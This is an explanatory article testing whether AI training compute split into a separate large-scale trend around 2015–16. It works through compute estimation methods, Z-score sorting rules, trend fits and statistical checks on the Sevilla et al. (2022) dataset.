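# The large-scale era hypothesis: did AI training runs split into two trends around 2015–16?

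## What does it mean to say that AI training entered a large-scale era?

The large-scale era hypothesis is the claim that AI training split into two trends in late 2015, when some developers began using far more computation than the rest. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, after collecting estimates for 123 notable models going back to 1952. They divided this history into three eras. Before deep learning, the computation used to train notable models doubled about every 20 months, close to the pace at which chips improved. From about 2010, when researchers took up deep learning (neural networks with many layers), it doubled about every six months. In late 2015, large corporations began training some models with ten to a thousand times the computation of others from the same period, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing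 program. The computation used for these larger models seemed to grow more slowly, doubling about every ten months.

The word "era" covers two kinds of change. Around 2010, training compute began growing faster across the whole field. In 2015, according to the study, ordinary models continued on the same trend, while a second trend began among models trained with more compute. The large-scale era is therefore a period with two simultaneous trends, and most models published in it are not large-scale. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction" between the two groups. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a plain summary from the research group that maintains the dataset, lists the three eras among the study's "more speculative" contributions.

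The data can be read in three ways. The first is that a separate regime of large-scale models began in 2015, with its own budgets and growth rate, and new models kept joining it. The second is that the group is a product of selection. Compute varies enormously among models published in any one year, so picking out the largest will produce a set far above the rest, whether or not anything happened in 2015. The third is that the gap was real but came from a handful of developers who chose to spend far more than anyone else on a few showpiece projects. Those choices look like a trend because the dataset has so few other models that used as much compute.

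If the large-scale era is a real regime, the gap should remain when "largest" is defined differently. If the gap is a selection effect, the same sorting rule should produce one in other years too. If a few developers made the gap, removing their models should close most of it.

### How to count the arithmetic in a training run

Training a neural network means running examples through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes in the model's final training run. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. The total excludes any use of the model after training. It also excludes earlier trial runs, because researchers seldom report them.

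Some developers publish the total compute used to train a model. For other models, analysts can estimate it with two methods, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez described in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* in 2018. They measured compute per model rather than the capacity of whole data centers because they thought it was most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

The more exact method is to count operations from the model's design. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) passes forward through the network, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The network then needs a backward pass to work out how to change each parameter. For each layer the backward pass involves two calculations, one for the layer's own parameters and one for the error to hand back to the layer before, and each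 costs about as much as the forward pass. So the backward pass adds 4 FLOP, and the total comes to 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is a good example because OpenAI published the figures needed to calculate its training compute. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion is 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Tom Brown and colleagues got 3.14 × 10²³ in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) because they used the slightly more precise count of 174.6 billion parameters.

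The rule is still standard. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to models in the Qwen3 family. For mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only part of the network, analysts adjust the rule by counting only the parameters active for a given token.

When a developer does not disclose the design or the amount of data, the analyst can work from the hardware instead:

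training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their advertised peak speed that the chips reach. It falls well short of one because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) describes GPT-3's run as 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips working for 14.8 days at 24.6 trillion FLOP per second each. The chip's peak is 125 trillion, so utilisation was about 20%. Multiplying the number of chips by the seconds and the speed per chip again gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

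The estimate had to match OpenAI's published total, because Patterson and colleagues calculated the 14.8 days by dividing that total by the other two figures. They got the measured speed from OpenAI and the number of chips from an Nvidia press release. A fairer test replaces the measured speed with the 30% utilization rate that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends as a default for large language models. The estimate then comes to 4.8 × 10²³, about one and a half times the published total.

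Two methods of estimating training compute give similar results for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. Amodei and Hernandez counted its operations and got about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They also made an estimate from the reported hardware (two graphics chips running for five to six days), assuming 33% utilisation, and got about 5.0 × 10¹⁷. For a 2016 project that searched automatically for network designs, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4. In a similar comparison on a few models in Epoch AI's guide, they never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

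Based on such comparisons, Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two. That may be a little optimistic, because according to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, the team often assumed 10% utilisation and often had to guess the chip from the year of publication. Choosing 30% instead of 10% alone changes an estimate threefold. The group's current rules, in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, are more cautious. They give "confident" entries a 90% range of a factor of three in either direction, "likely" entries a factor of ten, and "speculative" entries a factor of 31.

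Still, errors of a factor of two could not put a whole group of models a hundred times above their contemporaries, though they could easily push a borderline model from one group into the other.

### Growth on a logarithmic plot

Training compute for notable models since 2010 ranges from under 10¹⁵ FLOP to well over 10²³. On an ordinary chart, all but the last few models would lie flat along the bottom, so analysts plot the logarithm of compute. Each step up the axis, called an order of magnitude (OOM), multiplies compute by ten. The logarithm of GPT-3's compute is 23.5, and a model with a hundredth of that compute sits at 21.5, two OOMs lower.

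On this kind of plot, growth by a constant percentage forms a straight line. A log-linear fit is the line that passes closest to the points:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × year

Here *a* sets the height of the line and *b* is its slope in OOMs per year. Compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year. Since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 ÷ *b*. With a slope of 0.6, compute grows by a factor of 10⁰·⁶, or about four, each year and doubles every six months.

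| Slope (OOMs per year) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 5 months |

A published slope of 0.4 may have been rounded from anything between 0.35 and 0.45, which means a doubling time between eight and a little over ten months. The slope of 0.4 that Sevilla and colleagues list is therefore consistent with the doubling time of 9.9 months they give beside it.

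Two trend lines for training compute can differ in height, slope or both. If they are parallel, one group of models always uses the same multiple of the other's compute. Under the large-scale hypothesis, the line for large-scale models starts higher but apparently rises more slowly, so the gap would eventually close if both trends continued. A line that starts two orders of magnitude higher and rises 0.2 orders of magnitude a year more slowly would meet the lower line after ten years.

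*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits one line to 47 frontier models (those with the most training compute for their time) released between 2010 and 2024. It finds a doubling time of 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 5.5. The narrow interval means that the slope is estimated precisely if one straight line is the right description of the data, but it does not show whether one line is right.

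### Z-scores, with five invented models

Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the models on the upper line by eye, then looked for a numerical rule that would reproduce their choices. The rule uses a Z-score, which measures how far a model's log compute is above or below the average for models published around the same time. This distance is counted in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread around the average. A model from late 2015 onward counts as large-scale if its Z-score is at least 0.76.

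Suppose five models come out in the same year, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before. The base-10 logarithms of their training compute average 20, with a standard deviation of 1.41.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Log₁₀ | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁸ | 18 | −1.41 |
| B | 10¹⁹ | 19 | −0.71 |
| C | 10²⁰ | 20 | 0 |
| D | 10²¹ | 21 | 0.71 |
| E | 10²² | 22 | 1.41 |

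Only E passes the threshold, but the five models are evenly spaced, so E is no further from D than D is from C. A model can therefore have a high Z-score, meaning that it is large for its time, without a gap separating it from smaller models.

Model D narrowly misses the large-scale group. If its compute estimate were too low by a factor of two, correcting it would raise D's Z-score to 0.85 and put it in the group, so ordinary error in compute estimates can change which models are included. A model's score also depends on the other models it is compared with. If E had a hundred times more compute, its Z-score would rise only from 1.41 to 1.75, because E itself raises both the average and the spread. D's score would fall to 0.29, even though its own compute had not changed.

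Epoch AI's later database used "large-scale" differently, for any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Because that threshold is fixed, more and more unremarkable models cross it as the field grows. Below, "large-scale" has the 2022 meaning, which is based on a Z-score threshold that moves with the field.

### One trend or two

Whether we fit one trend or two changes the growth rate we estimate from the same data. Suppose the training compute of ordinary models grows at a steady rate, and a second group of models appears halfway through the period, using two orders of magnitude more. A single line fitted to all the models will be steeper than the ordinary trend because the higher group appears only in the later years. Sevilla and colleagues think this happened to Amodei and Hernandez, who fitted one line to models from 2012 to 2018 and found a doubling time of 3.4 months.

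Heim (2023), in a summary also titled *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, points out that the longer period covered by the 2022 study would explain the difference even without a second trend. Amodei and Hernandez also saw a change in 2016, when the last of their four eras began. They attributed it to specialised chips and to methods that let many more chips work on one model at once, but they placed it on the same trend line as everything before it.

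The assumed doubling time makes a large difference to projections for the largest runs. Over five years, a doubling every ten months multiplies compute by 64, a doubling every six months by about 1,000, and a doubling every 3.4 months by about 200,000. In *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024), Epoch AI preferred a single frontier trend that had slowed to 4.2 times a year after 2018, whereas the ten-month doubling of the large-scale trend equals 2.3 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts recent growth for the most compute-intensive models at about five times a year, which would mean roughly 3,000 times more compute by 2030 if it continued. A five-year plan for chips and electricity based on the ten-month doubling would then fall short by a factor of nearly fifty.

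## What did the 2022 study measure and claim?

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the ten-month doubling time from about twenty of the 123 models in their dataset. The estimate therefore depends on which models the dataset included and how the researchers divided them.

### How a model got into the dataset

To qualify, a model had to learn from data, come with experimental results and improve on the state of the art. It also had to be notable in at least one way: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on earlier results, or use in a notable setting. If several papers described the same system, Sevilla and colleagues kept only the most influential one. They found candidates in literature reviews, histories of the field, earlier datasets, the most cited conference papers and suggestions from individuals. The earliest entry, according to the software news site InfoQ,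 is Theseus, a maze-solving robot that Claude Shannon built in 1952.

The dataset was about three times as large as any before it, but it still has few models from the earlier periods. The main fits use 19 models for the 58 years before 2010, 20 for 2010 to 2016, and 79 for 2016 to early 2022.

Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, so Sevilla and colleagues chose models from 2020 onward by their own judgement. That two-year period makes up about a third of the supposed large-scale era. They acknowledged that models people consider notable are more likely to be large and recent. They also relied mainly on English-language academic publications, which leaves out many closed commercial systems.

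The small models in the dataset also matter, because they set the baseline for measuring the gap. Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger dataset to contain more little-cited, low-budget work. If such work came evenly from all years, it would lower the trend line without changing its slope. This would widen the gap between ordinary and large-scale models even if the large-scale models stayed the same.

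By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates and found a similar overall growth rate. Training compute for notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, compared with about four in the 2022 study. This comparison covers all notable models together, so it doesn't test the size of the gap between the two trends.

### What the error bars cover

Sevilla and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in the slopes of their trend lines. They drew a random sample of models from the dataset, in which the same model could appear more than once. They multiplied each compute estimate in the sample by a random factor between ½ and 2, to reflect the likely error in the estimates, and fitted a new line. They repeated this 1,000 times and used the middle 95% of the slopes as the uncertainty interval.

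The random factor barely affects the result. It typically moves a model by less than 0.2 OOMs, whereas ordinary models from 2016 to 2022 lie about one OOM above or below their trend line, assuming their publication dates are spread evenly. Most of the uncertainty comes from which models happen to be in the sample.

The bootstrap also does not account for errors that shift many estimates in the same direction, such as assuming too low a utilisation rate for all of them, because it gives each model its own random factor. Sevilla and colleagues do not describe sorting the models again in each round, so the intervals also appear to leave out uncertainty about which of the two groups each model belongs in.

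### Sorting by eye, then by rule

The researchers picked out the large-scale models by eye and also marked models on their plot that seemed unusually low for their time. They then set a threshold for these low outliers too, at a Z-score of −2. This removed five models, often from fairly new areas such as poker, the card game Hanabi and simulated hide-and-seek, and left 118. Models between this threshold and the large-scale threshold of 0.76 were regular-scale.

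Neither statistics nor the economics of AI gives a reason to put the boundary at 0.76. In a footnote, the researchers called their original selection "an intuitive decision" that they had justified afterwards. The rule makes the sorting repeatable, but it is not independent evidence that there are two groups.

The researchers also chose the starting date by looking at the plot. They applied the low-compute threshold to the whole period from 1952, but the high-compute threshold only from around the time of the supposed break. A model from 2013 therefore could not count as large-scale, even if it used far more compute than its contemporaries.

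Sevilla and colleagues named 13 models that could reasonably belong to either group, which is a lot when the large-scale group has about 20. The 13 include Nvidia's language model Megatron-LM, Microsoft's language model Turing NLG and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. Large companies built all three, so corporate backing alone does not distinguish the groups. When the researchers tried lower thresholds that included more models, the growth rate changed little.

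The study's comparison window covers models published within 1.5 years of a given model in the description of the method, but within two years in the table of definitions. Because compute grows over time, the longer window takes in both smaller and larger models, which increases the spread and slightly lowers the Z-scores of models above the average. For a model near the threshold, the effect is probably only a few hundredths of a point, so it would matter only for models very close to it.

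### The two trend lines

After sorting the models, the researchers fitted a separate line to each group. The compute figures below are the values at the start and end of each fitted line, rather than the compute of particular models. R² is the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for.

| Period and group | Models | Start of line (FLOP) | End of line (FLOP) | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | R² |
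|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016, all | 20 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 (3.9–8.5) | 0.55 |
| 2016–2022, all | 79 | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10²² | 6.7 (4.9–10.0) | 0.33 |
| 2016–2022, regular-scale | 60 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²² | 5.9 (4.4–7.9) | 0.48 |
| 2016–2022, large-scale | 19 | 4 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10²³ | 10.7 (7.9–25.6) | 0.66 |

At the start of the period, the large-scale line is about 1,300 times higher than the regular-scale line, a gap of 3.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The gap narrows to two OOMs around the beginning of 2020 and to 1.5 OOMs, or 30 times, by early 2022.

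This helps explain why the study gives different sizes for the gap. In the abstract, Sevilla and colleagues wrote of "10 to 100-fold larger requirements", which fits the last two years of the data. In the results, they put the gap at two orders of magnitude, close to its size in 2020. In the conclusion, they wrote that the new trend started two to three orders of magnitude above the old one, which roughly fits the early years.

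The shorter accounts mostly leave out the dates. In their plain summary, Sevilla and colleagues wrote that large-scale models used two to three OOMs more compute than ordinary models "in the same year", but by 2022 the gap between the fitted lines was smaller than that. InfoQ reported a current gap of "one or two orders of magnitude", which was closer to the gap where the lines end.

The gap shrinks because the large-scale line rises more slowly, by about 0.34 OOMs a year compared with 0.61 for regular-scale models. If both trends had continued, the lines would have met in 2027, and the large-scale models would no longer have been larger than the rest. That would be odd if they belonged to a separate regime of giant projects.

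The difference in slope is uncertain. The two 95% intervals meet at 7.9 months, and the difference is a little over twice its standard error. This would be moderately good evidence of slower growth if the groups had been fixed in advance, but Sevilla and colleagues chose them after looking at the data. They wrote that the slowdown might be noise, and elsewhere they described the new trend as growing "at a similar rate" to the old one.

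The higher R² for the large-scale group is not strong evidence of a separate trend either, because the rule selects only models from the upper part of the range, and models selected that way tend to lie closer together than the rest.

### Numbers that do not match

The size of the large-scale group varies within the study. It is 16 in the table of main results, 19 in the detailed fits and 20 in the comparison of thresholds. The number of low outliers is five in the text and seven in a figure caption. These differences hardly affect the growth rate:

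| Large-scale models counted | Doubling time in months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 |
| 19 | 10.7 | 7.9–25.6 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 7.6–21.9 |

A more serious discrepancy is in the table of main results, which lists the trend for ordinary models as ending at 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2022, while the detailed fits give 2 × 10²². The lower figure cannot be right, because the table also has the trend starting at 7 × 10¹⁴ in 2010 and doubling every 5.7 months, which brings it to about 3 × 10²² by 2022. Calculating the gap from the table gives large-scale models 400,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones, when the correct figure is about 40.

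Descriptions of total growth since 2010 also differ. Sevilla and colleagues gave a factor of ten billion in their plain summary, while Lennart Heim gave 55 million in his 2023 account of their work. The fitted line for all models since 2010 rises from 1 × 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²², a factor of 60 million, so Heim's figure describes the trend. The factor of ten billion is closer to the ratio between the largest and smallest individual models.

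### The case for a separate trend

Sevilla and colleagues' main statistical argument is that training compute for regular-scale models stayed on its earlier trend after 2016, while a few companies trained models far above it. The line for 2010 to 2016 ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the regular-scale line for 2016 to 2022 begins at the same point, with nearly the same slope. If the large-scale models are included, the later line begins about three times higher and rises slightly more slowly.

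The match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers treated the two periods differently. The earlier line includes all 20 models, while the later one leaves out the 19 large-scale models, about a quarter of the total. Leaving out the largest models lowers a line whether or not they form a separate group. If the researchers had trimmed the earlier period the same way, its line would have ended lower, and the regular-scale line would probably have started above it. The slopes are also too uncertain to rule out a change in 2016, since the doubling time before then could have been anywhere from about four to eight and a half months.

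Their other argument is that the large-scale models came from large corporations, whose budgets "presumably enabled them to break the previous trend". Sevilla and colleagues called this a "drastic departure in funding" and cited outside estimates of what a few famous projects had cost. They had no access to the companies' budgets, and they wrote that without inside knowledge it was hard to tell whether these projects were a different category or a continuation of the trend.

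They also thought two trends better explained why earlier research had found very fast growth up to 2018 and then almost none. But they described a single-trend alternative, in which compute for all models doubled about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months after that. They preferred the two-trend account but did not rule this one out.

If growth among the largest models really did slow down, the cause is unclear. Sevilla and colleagues suggested four possibilities:

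- **Chip shortages.** Graphics chips were scarce and expensive from 2020 to 2022, but this cannot explain slow growth in the years before.
- **Engineering.** Very large models have to be divided among many chips, and building the systems to do this takes specialised teams.
- **Budgets.** Once a training run costs millions of dollars, it becomes harder to keep multiplying the spending at the same rate.
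- **Secrecy.** Companies may have trained larger models without publishing them. The slowdown would then be partly a gap in the data.

### How firmly the authors held the claim

Sevilla and colleagues were more cautious than the phrase "three eras" suggests. They called the large-scale trend "possible" in the caption to their main chart of it, wrote that there was "room for alternative interpretations of the data", and warned against drawing strong conclusions from a biased dataset that probably contained mistakes. In their plain summary, they acknowledged that the trend might be just noise, but said that it changed little under different thresholds and that certainty would require more data.

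Later accounts of the study left out much of this caution. InfoQ reported that the team had "noticed" a new trend but didn't mention that they had first picked out the models in it by eye. Heim's summary also presents the trend as a finding, with a gap of two to three orders of magnitude and a doubling time of ten months.

Epoch AI later used the dataset to project the compute of the largest future models, fitting one line to all models since 2010 instead of using the large-scale trend. The line had a doubling time of about six months, and Epoch AI assumed that growth would eventually slow to the pace of Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in chips. Its median projection for the largest model in 2025 was about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Extending the large-scale trend to the start of 2025 gives about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth as much.

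## Could the sorting rule have created the group?

Soon after the study appeared in 2022, a reader objected in an online discussion that "large-scale" looked like a new label for the few most expensive models of each year. The reader asked why Microsoft's Turing NLG, Google's GShard and Switch, and GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI, did not count as large-scale, and whether it was only because someone had trained something bigger around the same time.

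Jaime Sevilla replied that the suspicion was reasonable but defended the distinction, arguing that companies had abruptly raised their budgets for a few flagship models around 2016 and that two trends explained those jumps better than one. Sevilla also admitted that the selection rested partly on intuition and that the paper should have said more about other thresholds. Sevilla and colleagues then added a comparison of thresholds to a revised version.

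### Why moving the threshold settles little

Three of the reader's four examples (all but GPT-J) are among the 13 systems that Sevilla and colleagues would accept on either side of the line. The list is a mixed one. It has Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, and NASv3, Google's automated search for network designs. It also has OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and two large Asian language models, PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA. Lowering the threshold brings more borderline models into the large-scale group, with these results:

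| Z-score threshold | Large-scale models | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Start and end of line (FLOP) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 (7.6–21.9) | 3 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²³ | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 (7.8–19.5) | 3 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²³ | 0.57 |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 (8.3–22.1) | 2 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²³ | 0.49 |

The doubling time hardly changes when the cutoff for "large-scale" moves, but this would be true with or without a second population. Suppose house prices across a city rise by 5% a year. Prices will rise by about 5% a year in both the most expensive fifth of houses and the most expensive third. Moving the line between "expensive" and "ordinary" changes the average price of the expensive group but not its growth rate, so the steady 5% isn't evidence that the city has two housing markets.

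Stable membership would be better evidence of two populations. If an empty band separated large-scale models from the rest, moving the threshold within that band would not reclassify any models. But lowering it from 0.76 to 0.54 moved 12 models into the large-scale group, making the group 60% bigger, and halved the value at the end of its trend line. We would expect changes like these from slightly lowering a cutoff in a continuous range of models.

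All three versions also begin in late 2015, so they cannot show whether the rule would have found a similar group earlier. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI applied the 0.76 rule to its larger database, from 2010 to May 2024. Compute for the selected models grew by a factor of 3.7 a year (90% interval 3.4 to 4.0), compared with 4.1 for all notable models (3.7 to 4.6). The original large-scale trend had grown by a factor of only 2.3 a year. The periods are different, so the newer figure does not refute the older one, but over the longer period compute for the selected models grew about as fast as for notable models overall. By then Epoch AI had replaced the rule with a simpler definition of the largest models.

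### What one bell curve predicts

Suppose there was only one population of models, and at any date the logarithm of their training compute followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve. We can then calculate how many models the rule would classify as large-scale and how far above the others they would be. This calculation does not come from Sevilla and colleagues, but their published tables contain all its inputs.

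In a normal distribution, 22.4% of values lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average. If the 83 models in the threshold comparison came from one such population, about 18.6 of them should be large-scale. The study has 20, and chance alone would typically move the number by about four in either direction.

To find the size of the gap, we cut a normal curve at 0.76 standard deviations above the middle. The models above the cut average 1.34 standard deviations above the middle, and the models below it average 0.38 below, so the two averages are 1.72 standard deviations apart. To convert this into orders of magnitude, we need to know how widely models scatter around the trend.

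The study's fit to all 79 models from 2016 to 2022 has a doubling time of 6.7 months, or 0.54 OOMs a year, which adds up to about 3.3 OOMs over the period. If the publication dates are evenly spaced, this growth alone gives log compute a standard deviation of 0.95 OOMs. The fit's R² is 0.33, so growth accounts for a third of the variance and scatter around the trend accounts for the other two thirds. The standard deviation of the scatter is therefore 0.95 × √2, or about 1.35 OOMs.

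Multiplying 1.72 by 1.35 gives a gap of 2.3 OOMs, a factor of about 200. In the study, the large-scale line is 3.1 OOMs above the regular-scale line at the start and 1.5 above it at the end, an average of 2.3. So cutting a single population at 0.76 produces a group about as large as the study's large-scale group and about as far above the rest.

If the models all came from one population, we would also expect no gap at the cut, and there is none. The cut falls in one of the most crowded parts of the distribution. The study has 12 of its 83 models between 0.54 and 0.76, where a normal curve would put about six. Even at the peak of the curve, a band of that width would hold only about seven.

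The crowding also fits poorly with the bell curve, under which 12 or more models would fall in that band less than 2% of the time. A second group may exist but begin well below 0.76, which would support the reader who wanted Turing NLG and GShard in the large-scale group. Or there may be a single population with a lopsided distribution.

These figures are approximate. Calculating the trend's growth from the printed ends of the line, instead of from its slope, gives a scatter of 1.5 OOMs and a gap of 2.6. The study also compares each model with others from a window of three or four years. Because compute was rising within each window, the spread there is a little wider than the scatter around the trend, so slightly fewer models should pass, about 17 instead of 18.6. Neither correction changes the result much. The assumption of a bell curve matters more, because training compute need not follow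 one.

### The same rule before AlphaGo

If the sorting rule alone creates the gap, it should also produce one in models from before the large-scale era. Epoch AI's current table of notable models since 2010 has enough entries for a rough check. Below, three two-year sets of models are each split at 0.76 standard deviations above the set's own average. The gap is the difference in average log compute between the models above the cut and those below it.

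| Published | Models | Above the cut | Standard deviation (OOMs) | Gap (OOMs) | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2013–Sep 2015 | 26 | 6 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Oct 2015–Sep 2017 | 36 | 10 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Jul 2019–Jun 2021 | 85 | 25 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Among models from the two years before AlphaGo, the rule selects six that used, on average, about 600 times as much compute as the other 20. The six are Oxford's two VGG image-recognition networks, two image models from Microsoft, and two language models from Google, and nobody has proposed that a large-scale era began with them.

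After October 2015, the gap in average compute between models above and below the cut widened by about 0.4 OOMs. The overall spread widened too, so the gap stayed at almost exactly the 1.72 standard deviations expected from a bell curve. On average, models above the cut used about 27 times as much compute as those above it in the earlier set, while the increase below it was about tenfold. The larger increase above the cut may reflect a real change, but with sets of 26 and 36 models, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

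This check uses a database that has grown and changed since 2022, so it cannot reproduce the original sorting model by model. It also applies one cut to each two-year set, whereas the study calculated a separate score for every model. Still, the rule produces a gap of nearly three orders of magnitude in 2014, so it cannot by itself show that a gap opened in 2015.

### Evidence for a second population

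The narrowing gap is harder to explain with one bell curve. If the scatter stays constant, the models above the cut should stay the same distance above the rest, but in the study that distance halves. For a change in scatter alone to explain this, the scatter would also have had to halve in about six years. In the newer data above, the standard deviation fell only from 1.9 to 1.7.

A little of the narrowing comes from how the rule treats models near the end of the dataset. It can compare a model from early 2022 only with older, generally smaller models, so that model passes the threshold more easily. By the same kind of calculation as before, this narrows the gap by only about 0.1 OOMs. The rest of the narrowing happened either because compute for the largest models really did grow more slowly, which would be evidence for a second trend, or because a few of the earliest of them were exceptionally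 large, which would not require a second trend.

The large-scale models are also bunched slightly more tightly than the top slice of a normal curve would be. They scatter around their own trend line by 0.4 to 0.5 OOMs, compared with about 0.65 for the slice. A distinct group of similar projects would be bunched this way, but the evidence is weak because there are only 19 models. A single lopsided population, with a long tail of small models and a compressed top, could also produce this pattern. Epoch AI's table for July 2019 to June 2021 is lopsided in this way. Its smallest model is four OOMs below the average, while its largest, GPT-3, is only 2.7 above it.

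Sevilla and colleagues also argued from continuity between the trend lines. The regular-scale line for 2016 to 2022 starts at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the line for 2010 to 2016 ends, whereas the line for all later models starts at 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Sorting a single population would produce the same difference between the two later lines. Removing the top 22.4% of a normal distribution lowers the average of the rest by 0.38 standard deviations. With a scatter of 1.35 OOMs, that is 0.52 OOMs, enough to lower 1 × 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10¹⁸. The same cut in the earlier period would lower the end of its line to about 1.3 × 10¹⁸, and the two trimmed lines would no longer meet.

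The two lines for all models are still separated by a step of 0.52 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The standard error at the end of a fitted line is roughly twice the scatter divided by the square root of the number of models. This is about 0.43 OOMs for the 20 models of 2010 to 2016 and about 0.30 for the 79 later models, which gives the step a standard error of about 0.53. If compute had grown without any break, chance would still produce a step that large, up or down, about a third of the time.

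More data has not made the step clearer. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of trend to 333 estimates for notable models released since 2010, including a plain exponential and a version with a sudden jump in level at whatever date fitted best. The plain exponential had the better (lower) BIC, 1,352 against 1,361, but the version with a jump did better in 46% of resampled datasets, so the preference was weak. The best-fitting date for the jump was December 2018, with a 90% interval from April 2013 to October 2023. If a large new group of models had appeared in late 2015, the date should have been easier to find.

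This is a test for a change over time, so it could miss a second population that was small or emerged gradually. But it removes most of the support that the continuity argument offered.

### Which models are missing

In a single bell-shaped population, the rule selects about the same share of models whatever the sample size, so the number labeled large-scale grows as researchers collect more models. Adding a hundred obscure, low-compute models to the 2022 dataset would have lowered the average and moved some mid-range models above the threshold, even though nobody had trained a larger model.

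Many models from the years that matter most have no compute estimate. Of the 29 models from 2015 in Epoch AI's list of training cluster sizes, 18 have none. They include Faster R-CNN, YOLO and SSD, three of the best-known systems for finding objects in images. These probably used about as much compute as other image networks of the time, which would put them near the middle of the range. Adding them would reduce the spread, so AlphaGo would stand out more. The missing estimates may therefore have hidden some of the evidence for the hypothesis.

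The database's coverage is also uneven. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018, but 1,801 and 536 from 2018 onward. The supposed break falls in the earlier period, which has fewer models, so a change in which papers the team happened to find could look like a change in what researchers were doing.

The rules for admission have also changed. A model now counts as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, up from 1,000 in the 2022 study. It also counts if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Cheaper models must therefore qualify some other way. Where a developer releases several sizes of the same model, the database tends to include the one that used the most compute, which leaves out many models of intermediate size. Both rules would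 help make a group of large models look separate from the rest in recent data, even if developers had trained models of every size.

Sevilla and colleagues had no rule about cost in 2022, but they chose the models from 2020 onward by judgement, which may have had a similar effect.

### Looking for two peaks

A mixture model would test the hypothesis more directly. It would fit two bell curves at the same time, each with its own trend line, without sorting the AI models first. From the data, it would estimate the size of each group and the probability that each AI model belongs to it. For example, Turing NLG might be 60% likely to be large-scale. Researchers could then compare the BIC of this fit with that of a single curve to see whether the second group improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Neither Sevilla and colleagues nor Epoch AI's 2024 analysis reports such a fit.

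A mixture model can be misleading because two bell curves will usually fit a lopsided population better than one, even if it contains no distinct groups. A test for two peaks avoids this problem by checking only for a dip in the middle of the distribution too deep to be chance, but it can miss groups that overlap. If both groups had the same spread as the regular-scale models, about 1.1 OOMs, their centres would have to be at least 2.2 OOMs apart to produce two peaks. The gap in the study is about that size, so the test might find only one peak even if the hypothesis were true.

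The closest published test used parameter counts instead of training compute. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) looked at 238 notable models and found almost none with between 20 and 70 billion parameters, despite many smaller ones and 27 larger ones. To see whether the gap could be chance, they simulated a single population that followed one exponential trend with normal scatter in log size. In each of 10,000 simulations, they drew 238 models with the real publication dates and measured the widest empty stretch between two groups of at least ten models.

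The simulations almost never produced a gap as wide as the real one. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the probability at around one in 100,000, though 10,000 simulations are too few to directly measure a probability that small. When they repeated the test on language models alone, the probability rose to 2%. For the "other" category, which includes speech, drawing and systems that combine text with images, it was 23%.

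The 2% figure is probably more reliable. The test on all models assumed a steady growth rate since the 1950s, yet the same paper finds that growth in model size sped up from 0.1 to 0.9 orders of magnitude a year around 2018. Some of the mismatch between the simulations and the data may therefore come from a trend line that doesn't fit the data.

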